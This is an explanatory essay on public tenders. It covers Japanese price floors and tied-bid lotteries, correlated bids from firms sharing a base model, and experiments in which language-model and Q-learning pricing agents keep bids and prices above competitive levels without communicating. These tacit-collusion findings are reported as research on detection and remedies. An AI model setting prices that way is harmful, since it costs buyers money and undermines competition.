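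Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a better tool can leave everyone worse off if everyone uses it. In their model, two firms hire one after the other from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a somewhat more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own judgement instead, it would assess the remaining applicants independently. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse overall than if both firms had used their own judgement.

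Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument applies only partly to tenders. Buyers do lose something when the firms they compare all have the same opinion of a job. But a bidder's profit depends on knowing what its rivals don't, so it has more reason than the employers in their argument to keep its own judgement. It would give up that judgement mainly because estimating is expensive.

The larger risk to the buyer is a contractor that can't finish at the price it bid. With separate estimates and careful bidders, the winner loses more than 10 in fewer than 3% of tenders. With one shared estimate and no allowance, this happens in 16%. If firms walked away at that point, and didn't bid lower because they planned to, each default would have to cost the buyer about 29 on top of the agreed price to wipe out the saving of 3.8. A half-built school could easily cost that much, but an abandoned mowing contract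 probably wouldn't. The next bidder is also less useful as a replacement, because it worked from the same low estimate. Buyers who renegotiate avoid the default but pay for the overrun, and firms that expect this can bid low on purpose.

The buyer's outcome depends heavily on how accurate the shared estimate is. If its standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, losses above 10 would occur in about 2% of tenders, and the buyer would get the lower price with no more defaults than before.

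### Japan's identical bids

Buyers can also protect themselves by refusing very low bids. Japanese authorities have done this on public works since long before language models existed. They use published formulas, so many competing firms work from the buyer's estimate.

The buyer's engineers calculate a ceiling from official tables of labour, materials and machinery, and reject any bid above it. They usually also set a floor, because they fear that very low bids lead to shoddy work and underpaid subcontractors. Local governments may reject any bid below the floor outright. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' subcommittee report on public works pricing (2024), the national ministry investigates bids below a similar "trigger price", and most such bidders withdraw rather than attend the hearing.

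Tokushima Prefecture's worked example shows how to find the floor. The design cost of a job is 8,103,000 yen before tax, made up of 4,584,300 for direct construction, 897,000 for temporary works, 1,626,000 for site management and 995,700 for general overheads. The formula takes a fixed share of each:

0.97 × 4,584,300 + 0.90 × 897,000 + 0.90 × 1,626,000 + 0.68 × 995,700 = 7,394,547

Rounding down to the nearest thousand gives a base floor of 7,394,000 yen, about 91% of the design cost. The prefecture doesn't disclose the breakdown before it opens the bids, but a firm that can reproduce it from the official tables knows the lowest price the buyer will accept. If the firm can do the work for that price, it has little reason to bid anything else, because a lower bid is void and a higher one loses to any rival that calculates the floor and bids it.

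Firms reproduce the official figures very precisely. In 2019 one prefecture cancelled a contract after finding that it had set the floor at 34,739,000 yen instead of 34,741,000. The winner had bid exactly the first figure, and a rival had bid exactly the second. In a 2018 survey with 653 responses, also cited by the Society, firms gave the official estimate a weight of 71% among the factors that determine their bids. Some firms aim just above the trigger price without first working out their own costs.

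*Bidding under Inverted Win-Bid Contracts* (Yamashita, Morimoto and Namerikawa, 2014) examined Tokushima's public works for 2012. In 83% of the "inverted win-bid" contracts, in which the prefecture also assessed technical competitiveness, the bid price nearly matched the trigger price. Nationally, winning bids on the ministry's works averaged 93.15% of the ceiling in fiscal 2020 and 92.87% in fiscal 2021, close to the trigger price's cap of 92%.

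Scoring by quality doesn't necessarily spread prices out. Yamaki and Yabuki (2021) explain in *Concentration of Bid Prices Just Above the Standard Minimum Price* that the national ministry divides each firm's points by its price. A bid above the trigger price normally earns 30 points for sound construction arrangements, and a bid below it usually earns none. A firm with 100 standard points, 20 for technical merit and these 30 scores 150/92 if it bids 92, just above the trigger. Below the trigger, it would have 120 points and would need to bid under 73.6 to score higher. Yamaki and Yabuki cite earlier researchers who complained of a "price guessing game" that wastes engineers' effort.

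Firms that calculate the same price floor can submit tied bids, which Japanese law requires local governments to settle by lottery. In Kyotango City (2022), a bid-monitoring committee asked why every similar water-pipe job on one day had been decided this way. Officials replied that firms could calculate the floor from the unit prices in the tender notice, and attributed the ties to the firms' estimating skill. A committee member thought it was wasteful for so many firms to prepare detailed estimates only to enter a lottery. Identical bids can also be a sign of a cartel, but the city had received no reports of bid rigging in that period.

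These officials and researchers attribute the ties to published prices and formulas, and to firms that have learned to use them, not to estimating software. Software could still spread that skill. Kyotango doesn't announce its ceilings in advance, partly because doing so would let firms that can't estimate costs win. A bid assistant that applied the official tables would help such firms similarly.

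One of two contracts reviewed by Niigata City (2024) shows what happens when the official estimate is off. The contract was to replace the air conditioning in a local office. The city based its estimate partly on suppliers' quotes for the equipment, so firms couldn't work out the price floor from public tables. Of 25 bids, 20 were void because they fell below the floor of 25 million yen, many at around 23 or 24 million. Two firms bid exactly 25 million, and the winner was decided by a draw. Officials accepted that the estimate may have been too high.

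The other job was laying a pipe to drain a stormwater pond, with a ceiling of 6.97 million yen. The city invited 14 firms. Seven withdrew, five of them because the work would be unprofitable. Two others didn't bid, three bid above the ceiling, and the last two tied at 6.9 million yen. In an ordinary market, firms would correct a low estimate by charging more, but here the three that did were disqualified.

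Such mismatches also occur outside Niigata. *Study on the Improvement of the Design and Cost Estimation System* (Wada, Nagae and colleagues, 2024) describes official estimates that don't fit actual conditions as a major problem in Japanese public works. The official tables use average productivity, and contractors told the Society's researchers that they can sometimes tell from a job's title whether it will be profitable. The buyer also misses out on savings. In a 2020 survey of 565 construction firms, 38% said they made no effort to shorten the work with new technology, and 42% said they made the effort but left the saving out of their bids.

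### Randomised floors

Some authorities now multiply the floor by a random coefficient. In Tokushima's example, six bidders each enter a three-digit number with their bid. The bidding system adds these numbers to the milliseconds at which the bids arrived and divides the total, 2,871, by 13. The remainder, 11, corresponds to a coefficient of 1.0055, which raises the floor from 7,394,000 yen to 7,434,000 yen. The 13 possible coefficients run from 1.0000 to 1.0060.

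The authorities had different reasons for randomizing the floor. Niigata City's 2018 notice limits its trial of random floors to larger civil engineering jobs on which the city expects a lottery among many bidders. Hakusan City aims to stop officials from leaking the floor and helping to rig bids, according to its *Revision of the Bidding System* (2022). Hyogo Prefecture explains in its notice on random coefficients that nobody, including the buyer, should know the floor before the bids are opened. The prefecture has used random floors since the 2014 fiscal year, and since April 2021 it has drawn from 211 coefficients within 0.05% of the base.

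A random floor makes ties less common but doesn't rule them out. A Tokushima bidder that has calculated the base floor has only 13 sensible prices to choose from, since a bid between two possible floors is no safer from disqualification than a bid at the lower one. If 14 firms choose among those prices, at least two must bid the same. Similarly, a Niigata official doubted that letting firms bid in smaller steps would help, because the city rounds the floor and bidders would keep choosing the round figure. Hyogo has 211 coefficients, which leaves more room for bids to differ, but a high draw can disqualify every bidder. If that happens and at least one bid lies within the possible range, Hyogo recalculates the coefficient.

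Nagaoka City's minutes (2026) list identical bids at the price floor as a separate item on its monitoring committee's February agenda. Randomising the floor still leaves the choice of winner to chance, only at an earlier stage. Watanabe and Watanabe (2024), in *Investigation on Risk Perception of Public Owner*, warn that awarding work by lottery may hold back firms that have earned the trust of their communities, and a random floor helps those firms no more than a lottery does. Randomising doesn't make the work cheaper either. In Tokushima's example, the floor can only move between about 91% and 92% of the buyer's own estimate, whatever the job would cost the firms.

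## Correlated prices from the same base model

Firms that estimate their own costs may still use the same base model to choose their prices. If the model tends to suggest high prices to all of them on the same tenders, the buyer can pay more even though no single firm's bids look high. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how this happens, looked for it in the bids of 20 language models, and asked whether anyone could detect it in a real market.

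### The lowest of several bids

Suppose two firms bid on many jobs, and each firm's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are above some value x is (1 − x)², and adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives an average lowest bid of 1/3. If the two firms always submit the same bid, the lowest bid averages 1/2. If the bids are opposites, so that one firm bids 0.7 whenever the other bids 0.3, the lowest bid is never above 1/2 and averages 1/4. Each firm's bids are spread the same way and average 1/2 in all three cases, so no one could tell the cases apart from one firm's bids alone.

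With five firms, the lowest of five independent bids averages 1/6, against 1/2 if all five match. The buyer pays three times as much.

The example works only if each firm keeps spreading its bids evenly between 0 and 1 whatever its rivals do. The bids must also vary for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a model's changing judgement of what the buyer will accept. The buyer's loss is measured against independent bids. Two firms that both bid exactly 1/2 every time would cost the buyer just as much as two whose varying bids always match, so its loss is the discount it used to get when their bids differed. The buyer lost the same discount in the previous section when careful bidders didn't realise they shared an estimate, because they bid as much on average as before but their bids no longer differed.

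Most correlations fall well short of a perfect match. If five firms' bids follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and every pair has correlation ρ, the lowest bid is on average this far below the average bid:

1.16 × s × √(1 − ρ)

Variation shared by all the firms moves their bids together, so it doesn't help the buyer. Only the variation specific to each firm, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), makes one bid lower than the others. If s is 10, the gap is 11.6 for independent bids, 8.2 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.2 for 0.8. Because of the square root, small correlations reduce the gap only slightly.

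### When firms would undercut each other

Fixed habits are a strong assumption, because a firm that knows its rival has the same price can win by bidding slightly less. Firms with different costs have a similar reason to adjust. When two firms follow the bidding rule from the introduction, a firm with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.7. If the shared model leads both firms to add 0.1 on one tender, this firm bids 0.8. But if it knows that its rival's bid also contains the extra 0.1, its best bid is 0.75, which is an addition of only 0.05. If the rival reasons the same way and also adds 0.05, the firm's best addition falls to 0.025, and so on toward zero. Xu and colleagues derive the same halving for an auction in which firms buy.

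But the first firm to adjust gains very little. With a bid of 0.8, it wins 60% of the time and expects a profit of 0.24, and with a bid of 0.75 it expects 0.245. A manager would have trouble noticing a 2% difference, let alone tracing it to a rival's software.

Larger errors can also survive if a firm checks its software crudely. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, compared two kinds of bidder in a setting where everyone knows what the item is worth to everyone else. Bidders who consider changing each recommended bid outbid one another, and the price stays competitive. If bidders only check whether they would do better by ignoring the recommendations and submitting one fixed bid every time, the seller may get as little as 26% of what the item is worth to the second-highest bidder.

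Their worst case can be restated as a tender. Two firms can each do a job at no cost, and the buyer will pay at most 1, so competition should drive the price to zero. A shared tool recommends the same price to both, and a coin toss decides who wins. For any p between 0.37 and 1, the chance that the recommended price is at least p is 0.37/p. The price then averages 0.74, and each firm earns 0.37 on average. A firm that instead always bid p would win whenever the recommendation was higher, and would earn an average of p × 0.37/p = 0.37, the same as before. No fixed bid does better, so a firm that tests the tool against fixed bids finds nothing wrong with it. But a firm that bid slightly below each recommendation would win every time and earn nearly 0.74. Firms that compare their losing bids with the winner's price are likely to discover fairly quickly that undercutting earns more, at least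 when the two bids are close.

A language model that sets prices with little supervision may not adjust for a rival using the same model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. When the instructions rewarded a pair for giving different answers, two copies of one model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 8% for two different models and 4% for two people. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure. Telling a model that it faced a copy of itself lowered the matching rate by only two percentage points. Naming a city is very different from pricing a contract, where a firm has to bid lower than its rival, not just differently. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that competing copies of a model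 will move away from similar prices unprompted.

### Twenty models in one auction

Xu and colleagues tested whether copies of one model bid alike. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, as if three firms had set up the same model in their own ways. The resulting 60 bidders took part in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, for invented orders described by six features, including size, urgency and complexity. Each bidder went through 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are.

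Two bidders will both bid more for a large order, so the researchers predicted each bid from the order's features and then correlated the prediction errors. With a simple prediction from two features and a temperature of 0.3, pairs running the same model had an average correlation of +0.110. With all six features, it was +0.059. The strictest analysis also allowed for curved effects and interactions between features, and tested each prediction on rounds not used to fit it. It gave +0.053 for the 60 same-model pairs and +0.0001 for the 1,710 pairs running different models.

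| Temperature | Same model | 95% interval | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.070 | −0.025 to +0.154 | +0.006 |
| 0.3 | +0.053 | +0.030 to +0.078 | +0.0001 |
| 0.6 | +0.009 | −0.025 to +0.031 | +0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to +0.014 | +0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to +0.015 | −0.001 |

Under the strictest analysis, the same-model correlation was clearly above zero only at 0.3. It varied by developer from +0.17 to −0.05, so some models showed no such effect.

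The choice among the three analyses depends on the question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of how alike models are depends on what one counts as independent behaviour. An investigator who wants evidence of unexplained similarity should use the strictest analysis. A buyer might care more about a looser one, because if two copies of a model overprice urgent jobs in the same way, the buyer pays too much whether or not a statistician could have predicted the similarity.

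An effect of this size hardly matters to a buyer. Suppose five firms bid for a job that costs £100,000, and their bids vary by 10% for reasons outsiders can't explain. If all five use the same model and each pair of bids has a correlation of 0.053, the formula above puts the lowest bid about £310 higher than if the bids were independent. If only two of the five share a model, the increase is about £30. Even at +0.17, the strongest result for any developer, the increase with all five firms on one model would be about £1,000.

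These calculations use a number from an artificial setting. The orders were synthetic, and the auction sold to the highest bidder, while a tender buys from the lowest. The arithmetic is the same in reverse, but a model could well bid differently in the two tasks. Most of the models were also small or old, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and firms now have access to much stronger ones.

Bids for real contracts could be more correlated than this, even between different models. Xu and colleagues contrast their result with the highly correlated forecasting errors in Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Their explanation is that forecasting questions have true answers, which all good models approach in similar ways, while bidding strategy has none. A firm bidding for a building contract has to estimate its cost, which is a forecasting problem, before it can choose a margin, so the low correlation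 would apply only to the margin.

The prompt and the data may matter as much as the model. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), AI agents bid for advertising space on behalf of different brands, and the only thing that varied together across the agents was a signal about current demand. The brands' bids correlated at +0.78 when the prompts told the agents to judge the conversation in which the advert would appear, but at +0.06 when the prompts told them to calculate a bid. Firms that give a model the same market report and ask what price feels right may therefore bid much more alike than firms that only share the model.

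### More randomness as a remedy

The correlation weakened as the temperature rose. This decline is probably real, because when Xu and colleagues randomly shuffled the temperature labels, they found an equally steep trend only about 0.2% of the time. They therefore suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature setting.

Firms would have a reason to resist a higher temperature. The dispersion of bids rose from 10.1 to 18.1 as the temperature increased. Scattered bids help the buyer but hurt each firm, because a very noisy price is usually either too high to win or lower than it needed to be.

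Some newer models also no longer let users change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets it to a value other than the default. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, users report an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported. Xu's models showed no correlation at 1, so the default may already do what a regulator would ask for. But newer models reason at length before they answer, which could lead copies of the same model back to the same price.

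A high temperature does not remove all similarity either. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of a model at the highest setting still matched more often than people did when rewarded for differing. Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random worked better, reducing matches between copies to 12%. If a bid assistant passes the figures to an ordinary pricing formula, the formula gives the same result at any temperature.

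### What one firm's bids can show

Xu and colleagues show that checking for overpricing by comparing one firm's bids with the competitive level can't detect the kind of correlation described here. In the example of two bids, each firm's record is the same whether or not its rival's bids match, so any test that uses only that record must give the same result in both cases. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will also flag matching firms 5% of the time. In the paper's simulations, this was still true after 20,000 bids, while a test that compared pairs of bidders found the correlation every time.

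The argument holds only if the common part of the bids is new in every round. If the shared software overprices for months at a stretch, one firm's unexplained high bids will come in runs. When Xu and colleagues made half of the common part carry over from one round to the next, successive bids by the same firm had a correlation of 0.40. Shared tools probably do make lasting errors, such as using an outdated fuel price, so a single firm's record may reveal more in practice than in the theory. Knowing which bids won also helps. A firm's winning bids average 1/3 in the independent case and 1/2 in the matching case. A buyer that compares winning prices with its own estimates might notice a gradual increase, though it couldn't easily distinguish this from the effect of rising costs.

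Testing whether two firms' bids are correlated requires many tenders. If two unrelated firms bid against each other 20 times, chance alone can easily produce a correlation between −0.44 and +0.44. An investigator would need nearly 1,400 tenders in which both firms bid to have an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053, and two gardening companies won't bid against each other that often.

### Honest bidders who move together

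Some markets do produce enough data, and Xu and colleagues used one of them to test whether more data would solve the problem. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows in batches of transactions. Companies called builders assemble these batches and bid to have theirs added next. The operator whose turn it is to add a batch normally takes the highest bid. Intermediaries called relays publish the bids. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

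The researchers removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and correlated the rest, as they had done with the language models. The builders' bids were already highly correlated. Among pairs that had met at least 1,000 times, the top 5% had correlations of about +0.91 or more. Some of these pairs were one company bidding under several names, which is legal and common there. Leaving out pairs with a known common operator lowered the figure to +0.81, and leaving out pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same moment lowered it to +0.50. A test that wrongly flags at most 5% of honest pairs therefore needs a threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. The effect of sharing a base model was about a tenth of the lower figure.

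Longer records don't lower this threshold. For 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times, Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 rounds and with 3,000. The correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed correlation only fell from 0.91 to 0.89. More data makes the measurement of honest bidders' real correlation more accurate. A test with that threshold would not flag five builders whose bids correlated at 0.50, although Xu and colleagues estimate that such bidding would reduce sellers' revenue by 4.6%.

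Honest builders' bids can move together for good reason. Most builders see the same key transactions, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the system, so a valuable transaction raises everyone's bid at once. But the builders' honesty is an assumption. Ownership records covered only half of the builders on the day Xu and colleagues studied, and some pairs that they treated as rivals may belong to one company, which would make the threshold look higher than it is. Builders that submit bids at the same moment may also be real competitors, and leaving them out would make the threshold look lower than it is.

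Ethereum's builders don't use language models to bid, and the study connects its two halves only by argument. Its general point that unexplained correlation is normal does carry over to tenders, and separate evidence supports it. Krasnokutskaya (2004), in *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, estimated that factors known to all the bidders accounted for 75% of the variation in their costs for road contracts in Michigan. The share was 66% in the version published in 2011. For example, contractors who inspect the same road all see bad drainage that a statistician working from the tender documents would miss.

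### Counting independent decision-makers

An illegal agreement and a lawful common owner can leave the same pattern in the bids, so Xu and colleagues propose that regulators count a market's independent decision-makers instead of trying to tell the two apart from bids alone. They measured concentration by summing the squares of bidders' shares of the leading bids. With 40 names treated as separate bidders, the index was 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping the names by known operator left 23 bidders and raised the index to 0.2277, equivalent to between four and five equal bidders. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding raised it to 0.2782.

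Counting bidders with a common owner as one is close to accurate, since names run by the same Ethereum operator had a typical correlation of +0.91. Firms that share a base model had a correlation of only +0.053, so they are almost entirely separate, and a buyer who counted five of them as one bidder would badly undercount the competition.

Partly correlated bidders are equivalent to more than one independent bidder but fewer than their actual number. The same problem arises with panels of AI judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models marking the same answers were equivalent to only about two independent ones. The usual formula, which *SynthAVE* (2026) also applies to AI judges, divides the number of judges n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. It suits votes and averages but overstates how much correlation hurts a buyer who pays the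 lowest of several bids. For five bidders with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.7 independent bidders, but the lowest of the five bids is about as low as the lowest of three independent ones. By the same lowest-bid comparison, five bidders with a correlation of 0.053 are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones.

*Competition and the Cost of U.S. Infrastructure* (Currier, 2025) studied American state road auctions from 2002 to 2024 and found that the median auction had three bidders and that one more bidder lowered the winning price by about 10%. If two of the three bidders have the same owner, the buyer loses close to that much. Going by the correlations measured so far, the buyer would lose almost nothing if the two were separate firms that had asked the same chatbot about their margins.

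Buyers can count owners from company registers and ask bidders which product set the price. Inferring from bids which bidders belong together is much less reliable. At one threshold, a method that Xu and colleagues tested split one operator's five names into separate groups and merged two operators listed as different companies in ownership records, which together held 17.5% of the leading bids. Xu and colleagues had data from thousands of rounds, while most buyers would have a few dozen tenders.

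## AI pricing agents that learn to keep bids high

Correlated bids can cost a buyer money even if every firm ignores its rivals, but tacit coordination works only if firms expect rivals to retaliate against a low bid. Firms could start coordinating without any manager intending it if they let software set their bids, and that software bids repeatedly, sees what rivals bid and adjusts. Researchers have seen AI agents keep prices high in simulated markets, but coordination is much easier in those markets than in most tenders.

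### When high bids can last

Suppose running a route costs each of the three coach companies from the introduction £330 a day. If all three bid £400 and the buyer draws lots, each expects a third of the £70 daily profit, or about £23. A company that bids £399 instead wins for certain and makes £69. It has a reason to hold back only if the low bid would lose it more than the extra £46 on later routes.

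For the general condition, suppose n firms with the same cost all bid the same high price, which gives the winner a profit of G. Each firm then expects G/n per tender. The discount factor δ is what £1 of profit from the next tender is worth today. It is less than 1 because of interest, and also because the same firms may not meet again. A firm that keeps bidding high expects

G/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = G/(n(1 − δ))

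A firm that bids slightly lower makes almost G at once. If the others then bid at cost for good, it makes nothing afterwards. Bidding high is at least as profitable when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Coordination requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. More firms make coordination harder because each gets a smaller share of the future profit, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

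High bids therefore last only if the firms keep bidding against each other, each can tell when another has undercut it, and the threat of low bids afterwards is believable. The threat is believable here because a firm whose rivals all bid at cost gains nothing by bidding anything else. Meeting these conditions makes coordination possible but doesn't guarantee it. Bidding at cost in every tender is also stable, and firms that never talk would have to settle on the same high price using only past bids. Whether software can do this has to be tested in experiments.

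### Programs that learn by trial and error

Much of the modern research began with Calvano and colleagues (2020), who let Q-learning programs set prices against each other. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices both firms charged in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it just earned plus the discounted estimate of profit from later rounds. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but their prices settled above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds.

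The learning took a very long time. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained similar programs and counted the training as complete only when the preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which is more times than any contractor will ever meet the same rival.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, put Q-learning programs into auctions where two bidders compete to buy an item worth 1 to each. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the other's bid, so it gains nothing by lowering its own, and the programs bid competitively. In a first-price auction, a winner that lowers its bid and still wins pays less, so the programs drifted down together to an average bid of 0.24. A lowest-price tender works like a first-price auction with the roles reversed, so bids there would drift upwards.

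Telling bidders the winning bid afterwards made the first-price auctions more competitive again, according to a summary in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023). A program given the winning bid can calculate what other bids would have earned instead of learning this slowly by trial and error. However, *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that the first-price result comes entirely from Q-learning, while the main advertising platforms use software for a different problem, spreading a fixed budget over many auctions.

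In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning programs also kept prices above the competitive level in simulated power markets, particularly where network limits were binding. Real generators bid against the same rivals day after day, but few contractors do.

### Language models as price setters

Language models don't need such training because they have already learned a good deal about pricing from text. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last updated August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents built on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. The firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and the cheaper firm sells more but doesn't take the whole market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent receives both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with its notes from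 the previous round. It then writes new notes and sets a price. The agents can't exchange messages, and their instructions don't mention that the rival is a computer. The competitive price is 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues told all the agents to put long-run profit first. One version of the prompt added that they should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the profitability wording, sometimes above 1.92. The researchers then tried to make the agents less patient by adding that early profit is better than late profit. In theory this should weaken coordination, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685.

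To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price down, but the punishment was very mild. Under the profitability wording, a rival's cut of 1.00 was associated with a cut of about 0.10 in the next round, and the response would reach only about 0.20 even if the rival kept its price down. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react to a rival that undercuts them, not on high prices as such, and that earlier studies inferred this reaction from correlations like these, from the agents' writing or from planted notes.

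The effect also appears in a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, and the price averaged 1.79, over two-thirds of the way from 1.47 to 1.92. They also tested GPT-4 agents in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both bidders, with 12 runs for each prompt. Agents reminded that lower winning bids bring higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

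### A construction-bidding experiment

*Large Language Models in Construction Bidding* (Heo, Park and Ahn, 2025) adapted this set-up to building contracts. Two agents built on GPT-4o each represent a contractor, the lowest bid wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each run has 150 tenders. Before bidding, an agent sees its cost estimate, its own notes and a record of the last 20 tenders, with both firms' bids, the winner and the actual cost. Both firms' estimate is 1.0 in every tender, and the actual cost is always within 0.5% of it.

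Both groups of agents were told to maximise long-run profit. One group was also reminded that lower bids are more likely to win, and the other that higher bids earn more when they win. Their instructions were otherwise identical. The table shows the average bid in each run as a multiple of the estimated cost, excluding the first 20 tenders.

| Reminder in the prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
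| Lower bids win more often | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.002 |
| Higher bids earn more | 1.056 | 1.039 | 1.049 |

Since both firms know the same cost, competition should push the price down close to that cost. On a £1 million contract, agents in the first group bid £2,000 to £5,000 above cost, and agents in the second group bid £39,000 to £56,000 above it. Bids settled within 40 to 50 tenders in both groups.

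Heo and colleagues call the high bids implicit collusion, although the agents' notes contain only plans to raise or lower bids and never mention cooperating with the rival. The notes fit a simpler explanation about as well: both agents followed a hint to bid high, and neither tried hard enough to undercut the other. Two agents that both bid 1.05 earn 0.025 per tender on average, while one that bid 1.045 against a rival at 1.05 would earn 0.045. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to plant a low bid and see whether the other agent retaliates. The buyer pays the same either way, but high bids that rest only on a hint would fall as soon as one firm changed its prompt.

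The experiment is also very small and simple. Its three runs per prompt show that wording can matter but give only a rough idea of how much. It uses two bidders, the easiest number for coordination, and GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Its most important limitation is that the bidders have identical cost estimates. Real contractors estimate costs separately, so a firm that loses to a low bid can't tell whether its rival undercut it on purpose or expected the job to cost less. Heo and colleagues suggest that similar behaviour could emerge in real construction markets within several months to a year, because contractors submit about 100 bids annually. That timeline would require a contractor to meet the same rival in about half of those bids.

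### Whether rivals need the same model

In most of these experiments, copies of the same model set prices for both competitors. If coordination depended on that, buyers would have a strong reason to want bidders to use different products.

Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference in the market that Fish and colleagues used. Their main agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model. They ran each case ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and repeated some cases five times with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive price of 1.47.

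| Two agents | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Alike, both patient, both see all past prices | 22% | 57% |
| One told to maximise only current profit | 10% | 36% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 21% | – |

Differences in patience and in data weakened coordination, though much less for GPT-5-mini, whose prices stayed far above the competitive level in every case. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly lowered prices. The larger model chose a price early and mostly kept to it, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. The mixed pair took 458 rounds to settle, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model. Keppo and colleagues conclude that unequal models can stabilise high prices because one acts as leader.

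They also varied the number of sellers. The average price was 1.80 with two sellers, 2.00 with three, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. They describe the last figure as 3% above the competitive price, but they use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 for every case. The competitive price falls as sellers join. By the same demand formula, it is about 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five, so the five sellers still charged about 15% above it. Adding sellers therefore helped buyers less than the published percentages suggest.

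Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared models from different companies. Four firms competed for 200 rounds using the cheapest Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, in 11 combinations run 20 times each. On an index where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is the monopoly level, markets in which all four firms used Claude scored 0.79, all-Gemini markets scored 0.72 and all-DeepSeek markets scored 0.24. All-GPT markets scored −0.15 because their prices often drifted above the monopoly level, which drove customers away.

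Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. A market with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than either model's single-model market. Only the market with one firm per model was clearly less collusive, at 0.02. That result passes one of Lee's two significance tests but fails the other after correction for the number of comparisons.

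Lee's records also show that every Gemini firm in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, so firms with the same model started from a common price without any communication. Once prices had settled, though, Gemini firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. In the markets that Gemini shared with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms priced about 0.06 lower and earned more. In a lowest-price tender, a firm that always bid slightly lower would win every contract, and users would soon abandon a model that never responded.

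The studies disagree less than they seem to because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues found that coordination weakened when agents had different aims or saw different data, while Lee gave every agent the same aim and data and changed only the model. Other results also suggest that changing the model does little to prevent collusion. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found broadly similar levels of collusion in pairs of agents from the same provider and pairs from different providers. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers who could message each other traded metal with five AI buyers in a market where the competitive price was $90. Trades averaged $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 when the two were mixed, with overlapping margins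 of error. In a separate test without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds.

A buyer would therefore gain little by persuading bidders to use different models. The instructions given to the model have a larger effect, and a firm that buys a bid assistant may never see them. If a vendor's standard prompt stresses the profit on each win, all its customers bid with that emphasis, whichever base model the vendor uses.

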